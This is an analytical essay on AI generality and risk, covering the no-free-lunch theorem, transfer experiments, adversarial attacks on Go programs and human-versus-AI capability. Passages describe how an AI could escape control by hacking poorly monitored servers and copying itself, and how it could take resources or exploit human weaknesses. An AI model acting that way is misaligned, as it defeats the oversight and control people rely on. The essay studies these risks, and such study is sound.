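Steven Byrnes, who imagined an AI doing all the world's research, quotes Richards in *Response to Blake Richards*. Richards says the no-free-lunch theorem shows that AGI can't exist if the term means a system that is "literally good at anything". But he adds that the proof covers all possible tasks, including "really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs an AI to do. For the tasks people care about, he says, "we don't have a mathematical proof".

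Richards instead has an intuition, which he suspects LeCun shares, that a system could be good at a remarkably wide range of things but not at everything people might want from AI. He accepts that a machine could be as general as a human, and perhaps more general. But he doesn't believe any single system will predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

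He concludes that an AI that is very good at coding might produce one that is even better at coding, but he sees no reason why the new one would be better at anything else. So AI could keep helping people to make better AI without a runaway process in which each version is generally smarter. He also doubts that such a system could escape human control, because that would require knowing how to manipulate people, and he doesn't expect a system that excels at programming to be particularly good at that.

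The first conclusion challenges Chalmers's assumption that other important capacities rise with the self-amplifying one. The second has a gap, because manipulation isn't the only way to escape control. An AI that was very good at programming could break into badly monitored servers and run copies of itself there. It would need to know that people were watching and would object, but it wouldn't need to manipulate them.

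### What breadth costs

Goldfeder and colleagues give practical reasons for a similar doubt. Resources are finite, so capacity that a system uses for one task is unavailable for others. They compare this with ecology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to various environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They add that markets work similarly, because firms that don't perform well enough disappear.

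They also cite *negative transfer*, where learning one task makes a system worse at another. This can happen because the tasks compete for space in the same network or push its parameters in different directions.

Their third reason is that planning is intractable in the worst case. If 50 facts about a situation can each be true or false, there are 2^50 possible situations, or about 10^15, and there is no known shortcut for searching them in the hardest planning problems. A specialised planner can avoid this by accepting only problems whose structure makes them easier to solve.

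Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose its architecture and training for that one task, and it was more accurate than any earlier system. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI that also had to fold laundry would predict protein shapes less accurately than such a specialist.

The no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to expect this, although they say it does. The theorem requires a system to do worse on some problems, but these can all be problems that nobody encounters. It doesn't imply that a system must get worse at protein folding to get better at laundry. Their argument is about energy, memory and computing time, which the theorem doesn't include, and a developer can often supply more of these by using a larger network or training for longer. Even the planning result concerns the hardest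 cases, and it also applies to people, who plan holidays and wars without solving those cases.

AlphaFold is also the wrong comparison for the risk arguments, because it shows a specialised machine doing better than a general one could, while the arguments compare machines with humans. A general system might be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and still be better at it than every biochemist.

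The paper allows one exception, a general system that "internally recovers specialization". Some large models already do something like this by sending each query to only part of the network. From the outside, such a system is still a single AI that does both jobs.

### Learning what a task needs

In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes contrasts two pictures of an AI. In the first, the AI is a fancier GPT or AlphaFold, which either has a skill or lacks it. In the second, an AI that can't fold proteins downloads AlphaFold, or, if nobody has invented AlphaFold yet, reads the textbooks and papers and tries to invent it. Byrnes thinks that Richards has the first picture in mind even when he talks about machines as general as humans.

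Byrnes then edits Richards's list of tasks, putting "building a system for" in front of each. He grants that folding proteins and directing traffic have no expertise in common, but says that finding out what kind of system would solve each problem, and then building it, involves much of the same work. He imagines giving the young John von Neumann 30 years, the scientific literature, a computing cluster and money to hire people, and asks whether von Neumann could produce a state-of-the-art protein predictor, a robot traffic guard or a factory for new materials. His answer to each is roughly "maybe", and he argues that a machine could run whatever calculations made von Neumann's success possible.

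Byrnes uses "general" to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than "universal", as in a general proof of a theorem. A system can be general in this sense even if there are a few things it can never learn. Goldfeder and colleagues set the field the goal of building a system that can *adapt* to exceed humans at any human task, which is close to Byrnes's second picture.

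A little algebra shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that learning any of n tasks takes a shared part, which costs u, and a part peculiar to that task, which costs d. Building n specialists from scratch costs n(u + d). One general system costs u + nd + x, where x is the extra cost of stopping the tasks from interfering with each other. The general system is cheaper if

x < (n − 1)u.

With 20 tasks, u = 8 and d = 2, the specialists' total is 200 and the general system's is 48 + x, so the specialists' total is lower only if the interference, x, is more than 152. If u = 0, sharing saves nothing, so any interference favours the specialists. Byrnes thinks that u is large for the upstream skills. Goldfeder and colleagues expect x to be large, and Richards's intuition suggests a small u. The theorem doesn't give a value for u or x, and neither does the von Neumann example. That example at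 most suggests that one mind can combine these skills, and it doesn't show that training a machine to code will produce the others.

### A team of specialists

Richards anticipates part of the reply. He points out that society is good at many things because it calls on different people for art and for science, and he wonders whether a collection of AI systems that worked this way would count as an AGI. Byrnes says it absolutely would. If his von Neumann-like AI couldn't write good advertising copy, it could train another AI to be a great copywriter and ask for its help.

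For the risk arguments the label matters less than whether the team meets the premise. Let A be a team of specialists a₁, a₂ and so on, and suppose that each problem always goes to the member best at it. The team's score on problem f is then

S(A, f) = max S(aᵢ, f),

the highest score of any member. Suppose the best human experts score 60 at research, at hacking and at persuasion, and each of three specialised systems scores 90 at one of these and 15 at the other two. Every specialist averages 40, well below the experts, but the team scores 90 on all three. It therefore meets Carlsmith's capability condition for those tasks, which explicitly allows for many systems working together.

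The formula assumes perfect coordination, which is hard to achieve. If a project needs 20 handovers and each succeeds 95% of the time, all of them succeed only 36% of the time. At 99% the figure rises to 82%. Human organisations lose work in the same way, so a team of machines needs either to coordinate better than its human rivals or to be skilled enough to make up for coordinating worse.

Whether a group of specialized systems meets Carlsmith's other two conditions depends on who or what coordinates them. AlphaFold, a chess program and a translation program don't plan together or understand power. If a person directs the specialists, the danger comes from what that person wants, as in the argument about misuse. If a machine directs them, it must be able to plan and to understand how each specialist's work would affect the machine's own power. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a central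 planner.

So Richards's doubt has little force against arguments that require only specialised systems. It matters more to the worry that a system trained for one purpose will also gain dangerous skills nobody asked for. That could happen only if the abilities come together without separate training for each.

### One factor across many models

One source of evidence is the pattern of language models' scores across tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor like the one psychologists find in people. They started with thousands of models on a public website, removed near-duplicates until 591 remained, and compared scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge.

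Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, higher than the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The authors expected to find four narrower abilities beneath it but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. They warn that their tests covered a narrow range, with nothing on spatial ability, which may have inflated the factor. Nine of the 12 tests also drew their questions from the same large collection.

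Later studies found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 well-known benchmarks, or standard tests for AI. One factor explained 75% of the variance, which the paper takes as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields.

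Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider set of tests and finds a weaker pattern. The first component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounts for about half of the total variance. Models score high on a much smaller second component if they are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. This component got its name when a colleague saw the list of tests and recognised the profile of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Many models had not taken all the tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores.

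Epoch AI also publishes an index that gives each model a single number. The method behind it, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes a single scale from the start, so the index's popularity isn't further evidence for a general factor. But this simple assumption fits the scores well, which is evidence for one.

### When developers improve everything at once

A general factor can appear even if no ability helps any other. Suppose a model's score on each test is the amount its developer spent, plus some luck that is separate for every test. A bigger budget buys more training for each test separately, and nothing learned for one test carries over to another. If spending varies four times as much as luck, measured by variance, any two tests have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. When K tests all correlate at r, the first component explains

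(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance. With five tests and r = 0.8, that is 84%. (Even five unrelated tests would give 20%.)

Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that have all of them, so developers pay to develop each. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claude's mix of strengths as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding tasks and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

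Release dates add to the problem. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives the example of a test whose results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. For 19 models with scores on all five of his main tests, the first component explained 90% of the variance. After he subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, the share fell to 77%. So newer models being better doesn't fully explain the factor. But it could still reflect differences in spending, since companies that release models in the same month may have very different budgets.

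Krakauer also argues that the factor is breaking up as developers build specialised reasoning models. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later figure comes from four models. Strong recent models also differ less in overall ability than a mixture of weak and strong ones, which by itself lowers correlations. When he adds models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of the variance on the same four tests stays above 90%.

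He draws on psychologists' distinction between a statistical factor, which summarises scores, and a causal factor, which is a real capacity that produces them. Only a causal factor would let us predict what happens when someone trains a single model to code better.

Even if a single factor perfectly explained models' scores, we would know little about how good any one model is at a particular task. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 11 and 12 at reading clocks. The correlation is exactly 1, but all three are terrible at reading clocks. Similarly, according to a Stanford report quoted in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), AI models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still can't reliably tell time". Richards said in 2022 that he would reconsider his view of scale if larger models, built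 and trained in the same way, stopped showing weird, silly behaviour however hard people looked for it. By that standard he had no reason to change his mind, but a model that misreads clocks could still be very good at hacking.

A factor that describes differences between models may also fail to describe differences between models and people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) includes human scores. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and about as well as guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. A version of the index with four separate abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one with a single ability. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the four abilities became stable only after the researchers added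 assumptions about how human groups and successive models should rank.

None of these studies includes manipulation among its main tests, so their general factors can't tell us whether it rises with coding.

### Training on one thing and testing on another

A more direct method is to train a model in one domain and test it in others. In 2022, Richards cited Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many kinds of tasks at once. He said its results showed that training within a domain still worked better than training across all of them. Later experiments changed a single model's training and measured the effects.

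In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They used 5,000 problems from one of four domains at a time. The table shows how many percentage points the model gained on each test.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
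| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Richards's point about Gato holds here too, because in every column the biggest gain comes from training on the domain itself, but all the other gains are also positive. Training on logic problems improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, probably because the model had already seen a lot of mathematics and needed only practice in using it. Some of the transfer may come from the model learning to present its answers properly. After training on mathematics, it got 19.6% of the science questions right, which is below the 25% that guessing would get on a test with four choices.

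The same researchers found clear negative transfer. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and then science gave 40.8%. Training on mathematics, science and logic together gave better results in science and logic than training on either alone, and slightly worse results in mathematics. The amount of interference therefore depends on the order and mix of subjects in training.

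The training method matters as well. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One version imitated worked solutions from a stronger model, and another was rewarded for correct answers. Both became much better at mathematics. On a coding test, the main imitating version fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, while the rewarded version rose to 40.6%. On a test of following instructions, the imitating version fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the rewarded version stayed at about 70%. They also tested more than 20 existing models, most of which had failed to carry their gains in mathematics over to other domains.

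These results support Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that negative transfer happens, but they count against treating it as unavoidable. No theorem about all possible problems could explain why the same problems help with coding under one method and harm it under another.

Richards's claim is specifically about systems that are good at code, and it has some support. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several proposed answers. Training on mathematics helped them choose between programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. *ROSS* (2026), which retrains models on their own attempts at problems, reports a similar difference. A version retrained on mathematics improved on every test of coding and instruction-following, whereas a version retrained on code scored about the same as before on tests outside coding. On three mathematics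 contests, the code version lost 1.8 points on one and gained 1.6 and 2.7 on the others.

There is also some evidence for Byrnes's upstream skills. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher that gave feedback. The model's first answers to coding problems were no better than before, but it made better use of feedback over several turns and solved more of them in the end. Its skill at learning from feedback had transferred from mathematics to coding. This is a modest example, since the two subjects are closely related and learning from feedback is much easier than inventing AlphaFold.

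The main weakness of all these experiments is their narrow range of subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six domains and found that mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, readily benefited from training in other domains. Its authors still conclude that reasoning is more specific to each domain than researchers had thought. None of these experiments tested whether training in code improves manipulation, which is a much bigger step than from code to mathematics.

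Richards's intuition about transfer may still be right, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. One system can be skilled at both coding and manipulation without the first skill causing the second. A language model learns from a vast range of human writing before anyone trains it further on code, and companies sell the same assistant to programmers and to marketing departments. Since Gato, building one system for many tasks has become the normal way to build AI. Epoch AI notes that models which at least try to do everything now dominate, although a few prominent specialised models remain. Such models can write code and, as later evidence on persuasion shows, change people's minds.

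The difference between Epoch AI's two worlds would still matter to developers and anyone trying to limit the danger. In the contingent world, models keep improving at every skill only as long as companies can pay for it, and a developer could leave out a dangerous skill by not training for it. That would be easiest for skills with no legitimate use, but research, strategy, persuasion and finding security flaws all have paying customers. In the deep world, leaving out a skill would be much harder, because making a model better at coding would also make it better at things nobody had chosen to teach it.

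## What happens when the environment changes or people choose it

Even if one system had all the relevant skills, it would have learned them in particular environments, which can change. The claim that a machine outperforms people across H, the human environments, treats H as fixed. But an AI that transformed the economy would create situations unlike any in its training, and so would people as they responded to it. Someone trying to defeat the AI would search for the situations in which it does worst.

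### Possible and reachable weaknesses

A machine that leads people on H must do worse than people on some problems outside H, by the identity between leads and deficits. Each of these problems is a *possible* weakness, and it is *reachable* if people could confront the machine with it. The theorem guarantees that possible weaknesses exist, but not that any of them are reachable.

A patternless problem, such as guessing die rolls, gives neither a person nor a machine an advantage. To make the machine lose, people need a problem that misleads it more than it misleads them. The sequence 010 misleads R, the toy predictor that repeats the last bit. An opponent who could always choose the third bit would make R wrong every time, but could do the same to C, the other 14 rules and any person who followed a fixed rule. If the opponent had to choose from 000, 100, 011 and 111, R would never be wrong.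 So it matters a great deal which problems the opponent can choose from.

The opponent may also have to make the situations that the machine handles badly common. Suppose a machine succeeds at 95% of ordinary tasks but only 5% of some peculiar ones, while people succeed at 60% of both. If 1% of tasks are peculiar, the machine's average is 94.1%. It falls below the human average only when more than about 39% of tasks are peculiar. A single peculiar task would be enough, though, if the whole outcome depended on it.

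### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to look ahead. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

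The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the adversary learned only from its games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which let it predict replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It began with random parameters of its own and played early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

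The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 new games.

A new adversary trained against this repaired version learned a more serious attack. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. Searching more positions helped, but even at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home computers, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

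The adversary is nevertheless a terrible Go player. Amateurs beat it easily, because they don't make the mistake it relies on.

People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several other leading programs.

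The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't predict any of this. Go is a single game with fixed rules, and a perfect player would have no weaknesses. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have weak spots because perfect play is computationally infeasible in such a complex game.

KataGo is far better than humans against normal opponents but isn't better against every opponent, so the average claim is true of it and the everywhere claim is false. It also isn't efficient relative to humans, because an amateur who knows about the ring can predict the blunder.

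### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with a cyclic attack under way to start 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that searched only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

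Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own, which by then used more attack positions. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third addressed a suggestion by KataGo's developer that a convolutional network, which KataGo uses, might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. They therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which has a different inductive bias, and it reached the level of top human players.

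The table shows how these programs did against attackers trained to beat them.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
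| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but didn't stop them. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it faced, but it almost always lost once that program searched further. All but one of the attacks in the table are variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but a program that learned to handle one often failed against the next. The exception is the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. A human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks.

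Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a new network design didn't remove it. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, which never exploits it. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack.

Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round procedure, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. An opponent facing a system that learns will therefore soon need a new trick, though in Go a slight change to the old one was usually enough.

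### What the attackers needed

The Go results offer some hope to anyone who might have to resist a dangerous AI, because they show that a far stronger system can lose repeatedly to a plan that people can learn. But Wang and colleagues worked in very favourable conditions. They could run KataGo as often as they liked, it didn't change while they trained against it, and losing a game did them no harm.

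Training the cyclic adversary also took a lot of computing, equivalent to 2,223 days on one graphics processor or about three weeks on a hundred. That was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the same share for a leading language model would cost far more. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness.

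Studying one system can reveal how to beat another that outsiders can't inspect. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a different superhuman program. At that rate, someone who could play 100 independent games would have a 99.8% chance of winning at least one. The human expert also beat Leela Zero.

How much this helps depends on who is attacking the AI and when. Its developers have better access than the Go researchers had, because they can examine its parameters and test it before release. People facing a hostile system that had already escaped their control might have no copy to practise on and only one attempt. If they had more, the system might change after each failure.

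An AI could search for human weaknesses too. People have one advantage, because nobody can freeze a copy of a human brain and try out thousands of strategies on it. But an AI could also learn human weaknesses by watching people, as swindlers do.

### Training a champion

Self-play is also a setting in which the no-free-lunch theorem can fail. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), considered players that cooperate in practice games to train one of them as a champion, who then faces an antagonist. In the original theorem for search, an algorithm's score depends only on the costs it has found. Here the score is the worst payoff that the antagonist could inflict, even with a reply that never came up in practice. If the champion chooses strategy x, the score is

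C(x) = min f(x, z),

where f(x, z) is the champion's payoff when the antagonist replies with z, and the minimum is over every possible z.

Their smallest example has two moves, two replies to each move, and payoffs of 1/2 or 1. That makes 2^4 = 16 possible games, all equally likely. Suppose the practice games have covered one reply to each move, with the results in the table.

| Champion's move | Payoff after reply 1 | Payoff after reply 2 | Worst case |
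|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Unknown | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Move 2 | Unknown | 1 | 1/2 or 1 |

The worst case for move 1 is 1/2, whatever the unknown payoff is. The worst case for move 2 is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1, which averages 3/4. A champion that picks move 2 therefore does better on average than one that picks move 1, and never does worse. As in the original theorem, the known payoffs don't help predict the unknown ones. But here a bad reply found in practice already limits the champion's score, so practice gives useful information even in a world without patterns.

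The choice of practice games also matters. Suppose there is time for two, and the champion then picks the move with the better expected worst case. Testing both replies to the same move gives an average score of 23/32 over the 16 games, compared with 22/32 for testing one reply to each move and 20/32 for no practice. Wolpert and Macready find the same ranking in larger games. They also show that the antagonist need not be perfect. In the example, move 2 keeps its lead of 1/4 over move 1 even if the antagonist knows only a quarter of the payoffs.

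So some ways of training a champion are better than others, even on a uniform average over all possible games. This removes one possible objection to self-play, but it doesn't show that a champion will beat people or be hard to exploit. Wolpert and Macready note that even if practice covers all but one of the replies to every move, the champion might still choose the worst move, because the missing reply could be the most damaging. KataGo's practice had the same kind of gap, because its opponent shared its blind spot and didn't exploit the ring.

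The theorem's failure is also limited to certain kinds of problem. Wolpert and Macready found that the theorem still holds for typical biological evolution, in which species adapt to one another but nobody selects a champion for a final contest. *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation* (Lehre and Lin, 2024) proves a no-free-lunch theorem for contests in which the goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can do better by changing only their own. Whether there is a free lunch therefore depends on what counts as a solution.

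### Games without instructions

An environment can also become unfamiliar without anyone looking for a machine's weaknesses. If AI transformed the economy, people would face new situations too, and much would depend on whether people or machines adapted faster. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't determine how fast either would adapt. Suppose a sudden change cuts the human score on some task from 60 to 40 and the machine's from 90 to 20. If people then regain 2 points a month and the machine regains 10, the machine is behind for two and a half months and ahead after that.

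*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar environments. The test comes from ARC Prize, an organisation Chollet co-founded. The system plays small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The games rely only on basic concepts, such as the idea of an object. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that people with no preparation had solved all 135 environments.

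The score measures efficiency. Ten people play each environment for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the human baseline. The score on a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions. The baseline is demanding, since most of the ten people would fall short of it.

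When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The best score The Decoder reported was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. A system that solved every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%.

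The two September scores differ mainly because the harnesses handle memory differently. On the Standard harness, the model carries only the notes it saved into each new step. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning between steps and condenses the record when it gets too long. In ARC Prize's tests at several levels of reasoning effort, Astra's score on the Standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum, but with the Provider Adapter it was above 98% at both. This suggests that most of Astra's remaining failures on the Standard harness came from losing track of its own work rather than from an inability to understand the games.

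OpenAI had already made this point about an earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8% on the official harness and 38.3% on OpenAI's own, which keeps the model's reasoning and summarises older material. Chollet replied that general settings are fair if every customer can use them, developers didn't design them for this test, and the settings and costs are reported clearly. The Standard harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, but the Provider Adapter seems at least as fair for comparing a model with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

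ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By September, then, an AI model could play these games well. In March, someone could still reasonably have argued that AI models do well only on familiar kinds of problem and are helpless in a new game that ordinary people can master.

### How unfamiliar the games were

A high score can come from preparation for a particular kind of game. The Decoder reported an experiment with Duke University in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness built by hand for one environment. It scored 97.1% there and 0% on an environment it hadn't seen. The official leaderboard excludes such harnesses, but it can't exclude models trained on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that earlier versions of the test became easier to overfit as developers tailored their training data to them.

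The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on this using Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. The result concerns Opus 5, so it doesn't show how much of Astra's later gain came from such training.

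The ARC-AGI-3 games are also much simpler than a changing society. Their designers chose puzzles that people can solve, and a player can experiment without harming anyone. Unlike the Go adversary, the games weren't built to find a particular system's blind spots. A model could therefore learn new games faster than most people and still have weaknesses that a determined opponent could find.

Real environments also differ in that those who live in them can change them. A powerful AI might favour changes that suit its own strengths. People can do the same while they still control how they use AI. For example, a hospital can make skill at hacking much less useful by having its staff regularly practise working without computers.

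## Which humans, and by how much

Some sceptics agree that only performance relative to humans matters, but doubt that AI will exceed humans by enough to be dangerous. A machine that outperforms any one person might still be no match for a company, an army or humanity as a whole. On some tasks, the best people may already be close to the best possible performance, leaving AI little room to exceed them.

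### One mind against a civilisation

Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is less clever than Alice, but he can use what millions of others discovered, along with the banks and messaging systems that help people coordinate. Like Chollet, Grace attributes human power mainly to what people share and accumulate over time, and on this view a machine as intelligent as one human would have little power on its own.

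She applies this to weapons. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. She concludes that we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

Suppose the project took those people three years, or 300,000 person-years. A machine that did the work of 100 people would need 3,000 years, but 10,000 copies of it would need less than four months if the work divided perfectly and no copy had to wait for materials. Grace's argument is therefore strongest against a single system or a small number of them, and she accepts that many AI systems together could outdo many people.

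Grace also guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing humanity's shared knowledge and at coordinating. But it may lack a place in society. A person's power depends on having a job, money, legal rights and people who listen. If an AI's wages go to its owners, it could do brilliant work for years without gaining any power. She adds that intelligence brings people only modest rewards, since someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

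Withholding money and rights from an AI works only while people can enforce the decision. A system good enough at hacking or fraud could take resources nobody had granted it.

### What games show about groups

Yudkowsky rejects the principle that no single agent can get much further on a problem than a civilisation that has worked hard on it. In the MIRI reply to Chollet, he points out that human skill at Go depends on accumulated knowledge. Players learn as children from stronger players and from a vast record of past games. Even the most talented person couldn't beat a low-ranked professional if they had to reinvent the game alone. AlphaGo started from the human record, but AlphaGo Zero taught itself and was far better than any human after three days.

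Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, and thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky infers that human brains work together inefficiently, presumably because speech carries so little information between them.

AlphaGo Zero refutes this universal principle, since one counterexample is enough. But it doesn't show that the principle fails for weapons design or politics. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can practise as fast as its hardware allows. Drug developers, however, have to wait for patients to respond, and generals can't fight the same war again to try a different strategy.

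The Kasparov game is weaker evidence. Chess is hard to divide among many people, because each turn requires a single move and combining a thousand mediocre suggestions doesn't produce a brilliant one. Building a bomb or an aeroplane involves thousands of separate jobs that people can do at the same time. One game also can't show how much of Kasparov's victory was due to his own skill and how much to the crowd's poor coordination.

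Yudkowsky asks why general reasoning should be different from Go, given that human civilisation also taught itself, without help from aliens. Civilisation did so through thousands of years of contact with the physical world. How quickly a machine could repeat or surpass that learning depends on how much of this physical contact it could replace with simulation and existing records.

### People with tools

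Grace also objects that "human level" keeps rising, because people keep getting better tools. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use image generators. If every new ability also becomes available as a tool, agents may never gain an overwhelming lead. Grace argues that a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent, though she doesn't claim that people would stay ahead.

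Grace gives three reasons why an agent might still do better than a person with a tool. An equivalent tool might not exist. An agent can also consider the final goal at every step, whereas a tool does only its part of the job. And using one's own ability is easier than operating a device. This last advantage matters most for quick tasks. Mental arithmetic helps someone compare prices in a supermarket, but a person making a large investment has time to find a calculator. She therefore imagines agents leading in rapidly changing situations while people with tools do most advanced science. That division would still leave some cause for concern, since a cyberattack can be a rapidly changing situation.

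The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, because humans can use tools and make other intelligences part of their own.

This is almost true by definition. Let h + a be a person using an AI system a. If the person always accepts the AI's answer, the pair scores the same as the AI. A person who overrules it only when it is wrong can do better, so

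S(h + a, f) ≥ S(a, f).

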